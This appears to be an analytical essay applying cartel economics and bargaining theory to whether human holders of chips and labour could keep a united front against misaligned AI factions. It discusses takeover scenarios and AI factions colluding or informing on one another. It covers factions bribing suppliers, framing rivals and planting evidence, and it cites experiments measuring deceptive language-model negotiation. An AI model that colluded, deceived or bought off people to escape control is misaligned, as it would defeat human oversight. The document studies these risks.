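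Ruthenis finds these arguments plausible but thinks a simpler one is enough. Powerful parties talk to one another faster and more often than they talk to weaker ones, so they have more chances to shape a deal in their favour. Ruthenis imagines a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet many times, and the first uses hints about the offer to win small concessions from its rival. The rival becomes suspicious, works out what is happening and makes a better offer than the tribe can, so the two nations divide the land.

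This can happen without either nation feeling loyalty to the other, which makes the story more persuasive. But history also has cases that went the other way, such as the East India Company's alliances with Indian kingdoms. Ukraine also received money from two rival powers, though Jehiel and colleagues thought it likely that those powers had coordinated, which fits Ruthenis's view better. A tribe that knows where to find minerals is also easier to do without than the only company that can make an essential machine. Frequent talks would help the factions agree on a joint offer, but they would still need the machine.

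The same disagreement came up in July 2025 in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). The post reproduced Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo in which misaligned AI takes over the world. Lukas Finnveden commented that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. GideonF replied that one of three such AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two, in return for perhaps 80% of all future resources.

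Tom Davidson asked why AIs would collude with one another rather than with some group of humans. A single faction that sided with humans could expose all the others. Davidson thought AIs could communicate with humans about as easily as with each other, and that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity. A faction that saw little benefit in additional resources might also settle for a small share.

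Suppose three factions join a plot that succeeds 90% of the time if nobody reveals it, and they would split the proceeds equally. Each then expects 30% of the total. If humans offer an informer 80%, informing is the better choice as long as humans would win more than 37.5% of the time after the warning. If humans offer only 40%, that threshold rises to 75%. If they offer 30% or less, a faction cannot gain by informing unless it prefers a small safe share to a large risky one.

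Finnveden supported offering such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought humans were unlikely to credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, and he put the chance below 50% even if the offer would save them. He also thought that once AIs were capable enough, humans would probably be unable to judge which factions were misaligned. A faction could exploit this by accusing an innocent rival. Davidson countered that people might easily understand some evidence, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control, but he accepted that the plotters might choose plans that were hard to explain.

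Ruthenis, who also took part in the discussion, thought that humans could not make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they could neither verify nor enforce it. If the superintelligence gave them tools for checking its promises, it would design those tools to mislead them. If that is right, humans cannot count on what they get in return for protecting an informer. They might still benefit from the information if they could check it without help from any faction.

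A plot is also harder to keep secret when more factions are involved. If each plotter independently has a 10% chance of informing, three of them keep the secret 73% of the time, but ten keep it only 35% of the time. Their choices may not be independent, however. Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. There would also be far fewer possible informers with two factions than with ten. Kokotajlo expected power to end up in just two centres, one in the United States and one in China, and thought a deal between their AIs could cut out the rest of the world.

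### Private deals between people and language models

Nobody has tested superintelligent factions, but researchers have watched people and language models make and break private deals in a board game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game Risk for four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective of conquering two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only their own and neighbouring territories. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players may promise not to attack, to share information or to send troops to help an opponent, but nothing binds them to what they agree.

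The researchers recruited 40 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who played 82 games, each with one human against three AI players. They then had AI players replay the same starting positions without a human. The six models came from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. Humans won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the average model and 44.6% for the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

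In O'Neill and colleagues' study, humans kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average model kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Only the gap between humans and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was statistically significant. The figures therefore only partly support the summary's claim that humans were significantly less reliable partners than the models. Even so, they give an AI faction looking for a trustworthy ally no reason to prefer a human.

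A model could keep an agreement and still be dishonest. Judging by the models' private reasoning, the average model sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of its negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.2%. The study had no comparable record of what the humans were thinking. Humans promised to send troops 0.063 times per deal, compared with 0.382 for the average model. They also talked to more of their opponents and were more willing to attack players they had negotiated with.

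The experiment does not test whether AIs would side with one another against people, because each game had one human and could have only one winner. It does show how much deals can matter even when nothing enforces them. In a larger set of games between models, an AI player that could not negotiate won 12.3% of the time, while one that could won 22.2%. When the researchers told a model to deal with only one opponent, it kept 77.0% of its agreements instead of 70.6%, in line with the theory that repeated dealings encourage cooperation. Its win rate fell to 16.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

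By contrast, a model told to deceive when necessary sent deceptive messages in 83.0% of its negotiations, kept only 62.2% of its agreements and won 32.7% of its games. A player who broke a deal risked only the reaction of the other players, who might never find out. O'Neill and colleagues suggest adding penalties for broken deals in future versions of the game.

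## Detecting secret deals and making defection costly

The chip firm with a discount factor of 0.9 turned down any single payment up to 40 because it expected the other members to notice a breach within the year. But faction A's letter was private, and the firm has good reason to keep its answer private too. If the others might never find out, the firm can hope to take the payment and keep earning its share of the front's profits.

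### Stigler's theory of secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, the economist George Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers want to collude and asked what prevents them. He thought secrecy of this kind was the central problem for any cartel. A member that can secretly break the agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so the others have to enforce it, but they can act only on violations they detect. Once they know about a price cut, they can match it, and the member that made the cut no longer gains business from it.

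Secret discounts are harder to detect when they go to one large buyer than when they go to many small ones. Suppose rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about a discount to any one customer. A firm that gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and one that gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. A firm that gives it to a single large customer has only a 1% chance. Stigler therefore predicted that cartel members would hold their prices for small buyers but secretly undercut one another for large ones. An AI faction that wants 20,000 chips a month would be a very large buyer, so by this reasoning a secret deal with it would be hard to detect.

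He also expected collusion to work best against buyers who report prices fully and truthfully, such as governments that open sealed bids in public. He expected it to work badly where the important buyers keep changing, because nobody can tell which seller would normally have won their business. A faction could deliberately create this difficulty by buying through a series of newly registered companies.

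A price-cutter will deny everything or blame a disobedient subordinate, so its rivals have to look at who is gaining and losing customers. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20. With a fair die and a 30% chance of losing each round, the player would lose at least 20 rounds in 50 about 8% of the time, at least 40 in 100 about 2% of the time, and at least 400 in 1,000 almost never. The player can eventually be nearly certain that the die is loaded, but only after losing a lot of money.

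Sellers can detect secret price cuts sooner by pooling their records. In one of Stigler's examples, ten firms share 100 customers, 90% of whom normally return to the same supplier. A price-cutter can raise its sales by about 50% before any rival becomes suspicious from its own losses alone. If the nine rivals pool their information, the price-cutter can gain only about 29% before they become suspicious. However, a firm contributing records may itself be cheating.

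This method works when a cheat takes customers from the others. But Faction A may want more chips overall, and could keep buying from every other member while it collected an extra 10,000 a month from the smaller firm. No member would lose a customer, so the pooled sales records would show nothing unusual.

### Punishing members when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models Stigler's problem as a repeated game. The members can see the market price but not one another's output, so a fall in price could come from a member selling too much or from weak demand. The members agree in advance on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to their competitive output for a fixed period and then resume cooperating.

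In equilibrium, nobody cheats. Each member can work out that the others had no reason to, so it knows that a low price is only bad luck. The members have to start the price war anyway, because if they overlooked low prices, each would gain by selling more than its share.

Starting a price war whenever the price falls below a trigger can be expensive, because the price can fall even when no one has cheated. In one illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars that no one provoked. Green and Porter note that these numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Other scholars, including Paul MacAvoy, have taken the same cartel's price wars as evidence that it could not stop its members from cheating.

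False alarms also make the chip firm easier to buy off. Suppose that in 10% of the years when everyone holds, the others wrongly conclude that somebody has cheated, and that they notice real cheating only 60% of the time. As before, the front collapses for good once they think someone has cheated. Holding is now worth about 76 to the firm instead of 100, because the front may collapse even if everyone holds. The largest payment the firm would refuse falls from 40 to just under 7.

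Punishment by price war has a worse drawback for a front that wants to keep chips away from the factions. The loyal members punish a suspected breach by selling more, so every false alarm would release the chips they had agreed to withhold. Faction A might even be able to trigger a false alarm by cutting its own orders until the price fell. Such a front needs penalties that fall only on the defector.

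### How long cartels last and why they end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys the evidence on real cartels. It draws on statistical studies with samples of 23 to 1,348 cartels, and on histories of 19 industries with 50 cartel episodes in total. It excludes state-run cartels such as OPEC because states pursue goals besides profit.

In the statistical studies, the average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the sample. In the industry histories, the average was 14 years but the median was six, because a few cartels survived for decades. Many broke up within a year. Cartel duration is hard to measure because cartels often collapse and re-form, and a researcher has to decide whether a price war ended a cartel or interrupted it.

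Secret cheating ended only three of the 50 episodes in the industry histories, while new competitors ended just over a third and bargaining problems about a quarter. The studies with larger samples attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating and internal disagreement, but they count open quarrels together with secret sales. For example, the 1989 study of 54 breakdowns that Cheikbossian and Mahenc cite attributes a third of them to cheating, but that third includes disputes over market shares.

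Levenstein and Suslow suggest that successful cartels invest so much in watching their members that cheating becomes a secondary problem, which could reconcile these findings with Stigler. They found that cartels prefer monitoring to price wars and often respond mildly when they catch a member cheating. In the bromine industry, a violator usually negotiated a payment to the other firms.

*Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* (Bernheim and Madsen, 2014) describes the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, whose members held special sessions about suspected undercutting by one firm, Jungbunzlauer. They apparently never changed the arrangement in response, and the cartel fell apart in 1995. The paper also cites a survey of 22 European Commission rulings that classed nine cartels as having frequent bargaining problems and deviations, and only six as running smoothly throughout.

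Their explanation is that a cartel whose members are too impatient to collude perfectly may do best by tolerating some raids on one another's customers, as long as prices stay above a floor. A front that wants money could accept this. But if the front's aim is to deny chips to faction A, each raid it tolerates delivers chips to A.

The evidence on large customers is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow found only one direct statistical test, and it supported Stigler, since American export cartels with relatively large buyers dissolved sooner. Customers tried to break the cartel in five of the 19 industries. Rayon buyers spread rumours that some producers were already cheating, hoping to make the others cheat too. But Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble bought from the citric acid cartel, and neither seems to have used its resources to break it up.

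Large buyers sometimes benefit from a cartel. German steel finishers received rebates on some of their purchases, which gave them an advantage over foreign competitors. An AI faction might tolerate a united front, or even help police it, if the front charged a rival faction more.

### What samples of caught cartels leave out

Most of what economists know about modern cartels comes from those that the authorities caught. In 1964, Stigler pointed out a related bias, that conspiracies are less likely to be reported or detected if they don't collapse into price-cutting. This does not necessarily mean that undetected cartels last longer than the ones in the samples.

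*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) shows that discovered cartels are a representative sample if all cartels have the same yearly chance of collapse and the same chance of discovery. When these chances differ between cartels, the sample is biased and can either overstate or understate how long cartels last.

Suppose the authorities discover 10% of cartels each year, and that half of all new cartels have a 10% yearly chance of collapse while the other half have a 50% chance. The true average life is about 3.5 years, but discovered cartels average about 4.4, because the fragile ones often collapse before anyone finds them. If cartels differ mainly in how easy they are to discover, the sample understates the average life instead, because easily discovered cartels have short lives and are overrepresented. In most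 of Harrington and Wei's simulations the bias was below 20%, though it reached 34% in one case. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both.

The number of undiscovered cartels is much harder to estimate. The same 17% could come from stable cartels that the authorities nearly always catch eventually, or from fragile ones that they almost never catch. A front that uncovered three side deals would also struggle to estimate how many it had missed.

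Data from Finland have less of this bias, because cartels there were legal until the early 1990s and could join a public register. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *Cartels Uncovered*, studied 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990 and found at least one known nationwide cartel in 69% of them. Their statistical model, which allows for years with no record of whether a cartel existed, implies that cartels tended to persist once formed and that almost all of Finnish manufacturing had them by the end of the 1980s.

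Of the 71 Finnish cartels whose contract terms were available, only 30% had clauses on monitoring and 18% had clauses on fines. Firms can watch one another without a written clause, so this does not prove monitoring was unnecessary. Also, none of these cartels faced a buyer trying to take over the world, and they had no reason to hide from the state.

### Audits, joint sales and payments among members

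Cartel members that do not trust one another's figures can each report their own to an outsider. Several European cartels used a Swiss company called Fides. Cartonboard makers sent it reports on their orders, production, sales and spare capacity, and it returned the combined totals. According to Levenstein and Suslow's encyclopedia entry *Cartels*, cartels often turn to a third party when trust is particularly hard to establish. OPEC's audit of its members' capacity is similar. An auditor for the united front could compare the number of wafers entering a chip factory with the number of chips leaving it, then check that each chip was running where the firm said it was.

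A joint sales agency goes further by taking over the members' sales. Every chip would go to the agency, which would deal with all the buyers, so the smaller firm would have no salespeople to make a secret offer. Seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies used such agencies, and most of these cartels were among the more successful.

The statistical evidence is less clear. The study of American export cartels associated a single sales agent with a lower risk of failure, but cartels with an agency had a median life of about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 for those without. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many of the cartels without an agency were not really fixing prices, and so had less to fight over. Stigler says an agency is poorly suited to custom work. An agency would also give faction A a single office to infiltrate.

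Payments among members can remove the profit from overselling. Stigler thought the ideal method was to inspect each firm's output and have firms that exceeded their quotas compensate those that fell short. In the citric acid cartel, a company that had sold too much in one year had to buy from a member that had sold too little the next. One statistical study in the survey found that cartels with self-imposed penalties lasted longer, although this may be because stronger cartels are better at agreeing on penalties.

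If the smaller chip firm sold 12,000 chips instead of 10,000, it could hand over its profit on the extra 2,000. But under a formula based on output, the firm would keep faction A's chip design, which may be worth far more than that profit.

### A bond and a better offer

Members could also post bonds. Each would deposit money or property with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it broke the common terms. Unlike a price war, this penalty costs the loyal members nothing.

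Suppose one member would gain 20 from faction A's offer, net of any other losses, and the others would detect the deal one time in four. A bond of 80 gives the member an expected loss of 20, which just cancels the gain. If faction A adds 20 to the offer, the member gains 40 and accepts unless the bond rises to 160. In general, a bond must be at least as large as the gain divided by the chance of detection.

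| Chance of catching the defector | Bond needed for a gain of 20 | Bond needed for a gain of 40 | Bond needed for a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80 | 160 | 400 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 90% | 22 | 44 | 111 |

The front is at a disadvantage because it does not know which member received an offer. If Faction A adds 20 to one offer and the chance of detection is 25%, all five members have to deposit another 80 each, or 400 in total. Loyal members eventually get their deposits back, but they need to have the money to begin with. Doubling the chance of detection to 50% deters defection as much as doubling every bond, and may be cheaper.

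Faction A could also promise to replace the bond if the member lost it. If the chance of detection is 25%, insuring a bond of 80 costs the faction 20 on average, the same as raising its offer by 20. The size of the bond then no longer matters to the member, provided it trusts faction A to pay.

Wrongful convictions make the bond less effective. If the front convicts loyal members 5% of the time, cheating raises the chance of losing the bond by only 20 percentage points, so the bond has to be 100 to deter a gain of 20. A loyal member then expects to lose 5 each time the front reviews its conduct, and may decide not to join. Faction A could cause more wrongful convictions by planting evidence, much as the rayon buyers spread rumours. The front should probably not share forfeited bonds among the other members, since that would give them a reason to convict.

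Even a correct conviction does not recover the chips. A bond works by deterring the member from making a deal, and a member that has already delivered what faction A needed may not care about losing the bond.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a building, a power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI used such images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, but the estimate had a wide margin of error, so inspectors who relied on this method alone could miss tens of thousands of chips. They would also have to find out who was using the site, because a company could rent computing time to faction A without moving any chips or knowing who the customer was.

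Information is far easier to deliver in secret than physical goods. In a few seconds, an employee could send faction A a password, the design of a security system or the front's plans for its next meeting. The front would still have its own copy, so an audit of stocks would find nothing missing. If the chance of detection were 1%, deterring a gain of 20 would take a bond of 2,000. The front would do better to limit how many people have such information, and to change passwords often enough that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

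Chips fall somewhere in between. They are physical objects that manufacturers can count, but they are small, valuable and easy to resell. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have found ways around the controls. Huawei's own AI chips contain foreign processors and memory, and according to Epoch AI, the company stockpiled and smuggled components of this kind.

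Chips can leak even when their maker follows the rules, because a later buyer can pass them on. A bond posted by the maker would not deter a reseller that had not posted one. The front could hold the maker responsible for where its chips end up. This would give the maker a reason to check its customers, but would also punish it for some thefts it could not have prevented.

Customs officers, courts and prisons enforce export controls, and a private front would have none of these. The controls are still useful despite leakage, since Horinger still has far less capacity than Colossus 2. A front could likewise let some chips through and still slow a faction down, but it would fail if the faction needed only a few thousand.

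### Who enforces the penalties

A trustee that holds the bonds can also take a side payment. If the five members each deposit 80, the trustee controls 400, and faction A may need to offer only a small fraction of that to get the trustee to overlook one breach. The front could require the trustee to post a bond too, but whoever held that bond could also be bribed.

Dividing the job among several auditors can help, depending on how many must agree to convict. Suppose five auditors would all recognise a breach, but faction A has an independent 10% chance of successfully bribing each of them. If a conviction requires all five, the defector escapes 41% of the time. If any one auditor can convict, the defector escapes only once in 100,000 cases. But if each auditor also has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accusing a loyal member, that rule convicts a loyal member almost 10% of the time. Faction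 A could also get a loyal member convicted by bribing just one auditor.

If the five auditors decide by majority vote, the defector escapes less than 1% of the time and wrongful convictions are very rare. But Dal Bó's pivotal promise was designed for this kind of committee, and it might let faction A bribe all five for almost nothing. To prevent this, the auditors would need a secret ballot, or bonds and reputations of their own.

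A powerful member can enforce the agreement itself, as Saudi Arabia has at times done in OPEC by punishing members that exceeded their quotas. In the chip supply chain, ASML could refuse to service a defector's lithography machines. Relying on a powerful member removes the need for a trustee, but it gives faction A an obvious member to approach first.

Governments have the strongest means of enforcement, and a front of private firms would need their permission because most countries ban cartels. Stigler noted that the most effective ways of policing a cartel, such as output quotas with compensation or assigned customers, are also easy for antitrust authorities to detect. The government in the five-member example could legalise the agreement and seize the profits of anyone who broke it. But it also issues the permits that faction A wants, so the faction has a strong reason to make it an offer.

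A government can also stop enforcing an agreement without being bribed. Some Finnish firms apparently believed the courts would enforce a registered cartel agreement. Hyytinen and colleagues know of only one lawsuit based on such a contract, in the early 1980s, and the court awarded damages. That case was the main reason for a 1988 competition law that voided the penalties in cartel agreements.

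## Falling human leverage and promises AI factions may not keep

A front that punishes a breach by collapsing can deter only members who would be worse off without it. If the chip firm expects its chips to be worth less every year, it has less to lose by taking faction A's offer. But it also has more reason to doubt the offer, because the faction may stop paying once it no longer needs the firm.

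### When payoffs shrink every year

Suppose all the firm's payoffs shrink by a factor λ each year. If λ is 0.9, a firm that earns 10 this year by keeping to the terms earns 9 next year and 8.1 the year after. The firm also gives later years less weight because of its discount factor, δ. The two effects multiply, so holding is worth

c + δλc + (δλ)²c + … = c/(1 − δλ),

and cheating is worth d + δλp/(1 − δλ). The no-cheating condition is therefore the same as before, with δλ in place of δ:

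δλ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

With the earlier payoffs of 10, 15 and 5, the threshold is 0.5. A firm with a δ of 0.9 cooperates when λ is 0.9, because δλ is 0.81. When λ is 0.5, δλ is only 0.45, and the firm cheats even if faction A offers it nothing. The table shows the largest single payment this firm would turn down at different speeds of decline.

| Time for payoffs to halve | λ | Largest payment the firm resists |
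|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 40 |
| 10 years | 0.93 | 21 |
| 5 years | 0.87 | 13 |
| 3 years | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | It cheats without a payment |

Even a slow decline makes a much smaller side payment enough to win over the firm. That amount keeps falling because the firm has less left to lose each year. At a λ of 0.9, the firm resists a payment of 16 today, but only about 10 in five years.

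If the holders expect a sudden drop in their leverage, the front can break before the drop happens. Suppose a firm's payoffs stay the same this year and then fall permanently to a tenth of that level. Cheating now gains the firm 5 immediately and loses it only 4.5 in the future, so it cheats. Oil producers that expect demand to peak have a similar motive to leave OPEC and sell while they can. The most dangerous time for the holders may therefore be when the factions still need them badly but everybody expects that to change.

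The members may decline at different rates. If robots replaced technicians while the demand for chips kept growing, the union would have a λ well below 1 and the chip firms might have a λ above 1. A firm whose payoffs grew by 5% a year would resist a payment of up to 81.

### A known last year

Suppose everyone knows that a factory run entirely by AI will replace the holders at the end of year five. As in any game of known length, cooperation then breaks down by backward induction, from the last year to the first. The front collapses immediately, even though it had five profitable years ahead.

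Uncertainty about the date can prevent this. If each year has a 20% chance of being the last and payoffs also shrink by 20% a year, the firm's effective δ is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58, and it still cooperates. At 30% for both, δ falls to 0.44 and the firm cheats. But the uncertainty has to be open-ended. If everyone is sure that the factory will open within ten years, the members can reason backwards from year ten and conclude that they should cheat now.

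The argument also depends on the members facing a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a member that expects the others to stay in the front in the last year does best by staying too, so the front need not unravel.

Members may also be unsure what kind of partner they have. Suppose the front has two members, and a member that holds while the other cheats earns 0 that year. The chip firm thinks its partner might be loyal, meaning it never cheats first. Holding in the first year earns the firm 5 less than cheating would. If the partner is loyal, the firm then gains 5 in each later year except the last, when it cheats and gains 10.

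With ten years left and a δ of 0.9, holding is worth the risk if the chance of a loyal partner is at least 17%, even if any other kind of partner would cheat immediately. That threshold rises to 27% with five years left and 56% with two. A selfish partner also has a reason to act loyal for a while, since that keeps the firm cooperating. Fudenberg and Maskin proved more generally that in a long but finite game, a small chance that players have unusual motives can support nearly any outcome that patient players could sustain in an endless one.

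Shrinking payoffs and side payments both make cooperation harder to sustain. If payoffs fall by 20% a year, the firm with ten years left needs a 40% chance that its partner is loyal, instead of 17%, for cooperation to be worthwhile. If payoffs are steady but faction A offers a side payment of 10 for cheating this year, the firm needs a 51% chance.

### How fast the factions could stop needing people

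A faction stops needing technicians when robots can build and repair its data centres, and stops needing chip firms when factories it controls can make both chips and the machines that produce them. It will probably stop needing human AI researchers first, because most AI research happens on computers. Better AI could then speed up work on the robots and factories.

The strongest evidence on pace comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range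 as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The public evidence does not fully support METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies.

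If the estimate is right that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it has more than doubled researchers' effective labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress depends on computing power as well as better methods. For better methods alone to double the overall pace, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where experiments matter about as much as labour, that would take roughly the square of the increase, or four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra guesses the figure is about ten times, but is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

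In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Human leverage may decline more slowly where tasks require judgement, because models are still weak at some of them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting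 harder to measure.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts extrapolate from METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

These studies concern AI research and office work, so they are a poor guide to how soon a faction could run a chip factory. Human researchers could lose most of their leverage within a year or two, while ASML keeps most of its leverage for much longer. Better methods will let a faction do the same work with fewer chips, which reduces chip firms' leverage. But they also let it do more with each chip, so competing factions may want chips even more.

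### Why a faction might stop paying

Falling leverage also changes faction A's incentives. Suppose the firm delivers chips worth 15 to A each year and A pays 10 for them afterwards. By not paying, A saves 10 this year but loses a yearly gain of 5 from then on. If the value of the trade shrinks by λ each year, A pays only if

5 × δλ/(1 − δλ) ≥ 10,

which requires δλ to be at least two-thirds. If A also has a δ of 0.9, it stops paying once λ is below 0.74. The firm's own loyalty to the front lasts until λ is below 0.56. With these numbers, there is a range in which the firm would stay loyal without a side payment and would be right not to trust A's promises.

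This makes the guaranteed income less dangerous than it looked earlier. With steady payoffs, an offer of 10 a year after the front's collapse won over any firm that believed it, however patient. A firm with a δ of 0.9 refuses the same offer if it sees a 2% chance each year that the payments will stop for good. If it puts that chance at 10%, A has to promise 14.4 a year to win it over, and at 50%, 54 a year.

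Faction A might have reasons to keep its word. While it still needs other holders, cheating one would warn the rest. After a takeover it would be so rich that paying the firm would cost it almost nothing, as Shulman suggested, and a misaligned system could still value honesty. But the firm cannot check what A values, and A may have no reason to pay even if paying costs little. The firm could ask A to leave the money with a bank. That would protect the firm if A lost interest in paying, but A could seize the bank after a takeover.

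### Goldstein's account of broken bargains

Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies their bargaining model to AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. In this model, two sides dispute resources. War destroys some of them, so there should always be a division that both sides prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if one side cannot trust the other to honour the division.

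Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot of 100. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the winner of a war in the first round takes what remains of both pots. AI has a 30% chance of winning in the first round and a 90% chance in the second. If humans fight now, they expect 70% of 160, or 112. If they wait, AI could give them the whole first pot, but in the second round they could expect only 10% of 80, or 8, from fighting, so AI would have no reason to offer them more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 108, so humans fight in the first round.

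Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 60 in each round, because humans would receive 120 instead of 112 and AI would receive 80 instead of 48. AI would promise this in the first round but would have no reason to keep the promise in the second. If AI's chance of winning rose only to 60%, the second round would be worth 32 to humans even without a promise, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

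Goldstein therefore considers sudden jumps in capability especially dangerous, and cites James Fearon's argument that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually. He proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities. He also notes that a rising power may be less inclined to demand new terms while it profits from trade.

The front's equivalent of fighting now would be to stop supplying the factions while that still hurts them. Because their leverage is falling, the holders as a group have a reason to refuse early, but each member also has a reason to sell early.

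Some bargains themselves cause the shift in power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, where whoever controlled the high ground would have had a military advantage, so no division was stable. He thinks bargains over an AI's right to improve itself, or over an off-switch, would have the same problem. Chip sales might too, since faction A could use the chips to become less dependent on the firm that sold them. Selling electricity is safer in this respect because A has to keep buying it, although A could use the electricity to design a replacement for its human suppliers.

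### Can people and AIs make believable promises?

A small literature asks whether people could pay misaligned AIs to cooperate. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values every unit of resources equally, humans have to offer it more than half the universe, and it may not believe that they would pay. The paper proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, using the function

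u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is wealth in dollars. Because u can never exceed 1, an enormous prize is worth little more than a moderate one. This AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. In general, humans can make a deal with it if it thinks that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

Under the proposal, an AI almost certain of winning would still rebel, and training on small gambles might not carry over to a real chance of a takeover. In early experiments with language models, it carried over substantially but imperfectly. The training would also have to come before an AI faction escaped human control.

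The paper also considers outsiders who try to hire such an AI. If the AI trusts them less than it trusts its developers, offering more cannot make up for that. The same logic can protect a front, since people also tend to be risk-averse. Suppose the chip firm's owners value wealth by a similar function, 1 − e^(−w/100). Holding is worth 100 to the firm, and cheating is worth 60 plus whatever faction A pays later. If the owners think A has less than about a 33% chance of keeping its promise, no promise is large enough to make them cheat. Owners who cared only about the average result would cheat for any promise over 400, even if they thought A had only a 10% chance of keeping it. Shareholders with many other investments may behave more like this.

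Humans also struggle to make believable promises. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers routinely test AIs in invented situations. An AI that receives an offer may suspect another test, particularly since developers have an incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, as Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer. Lukas Finnveden and two co-authors have proposed that AI companies attach a credible label to genuine offers and compensate AIs they deceive in safety tests.

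Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish, so the experiment is better evidence that an AI will respond to an offer than that payment can buy its loyalty.

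Legal rights might strengthen human promises. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AIs should be able to own property and enter contracts, so they have an alternative to seizing power. A chip firm cannot grant such rights, but a front that includes a government might. Even then, an AI has to believe that the front will last long enough to keep its promises. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends small payments partly because humans can make them repeatedly and build a track record.

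Humans and an AI faction need less trust in each other when each can immediately check what the other delivers. For example, a faction could give humans evidence of a rival's plot in return for computing time. A promise never to attempt a takeover is much harder to trade because nobody can verify it when it is made.

### When decline outweighs distrust

The two effects meet in the firm's decision. Let L be the largest payment it would turn down, u what faction A pays immediately, F the present value of what A promises for later, and q the chance of receiving it. If the firm cares only about the average result, it defects when

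u + qF > L.

Falling leverage lowers L, and distrust lowers q. The table shows how much trust the firm needs to accept a promise worth 100, with or without an immediate payment of 10.

| λ | L | Trust needed for the promise alone | Trust needed with 10 paid now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8% | None |
| 0.5 | Below 0 | None | None |

Distrust of AI factions' promises protects the united front when human leverage falls slowly and most of the reward comes later. It does little once leverage is falling by a fifth a year, because even a modest immediate payment is then enough to persuade a member to defect.

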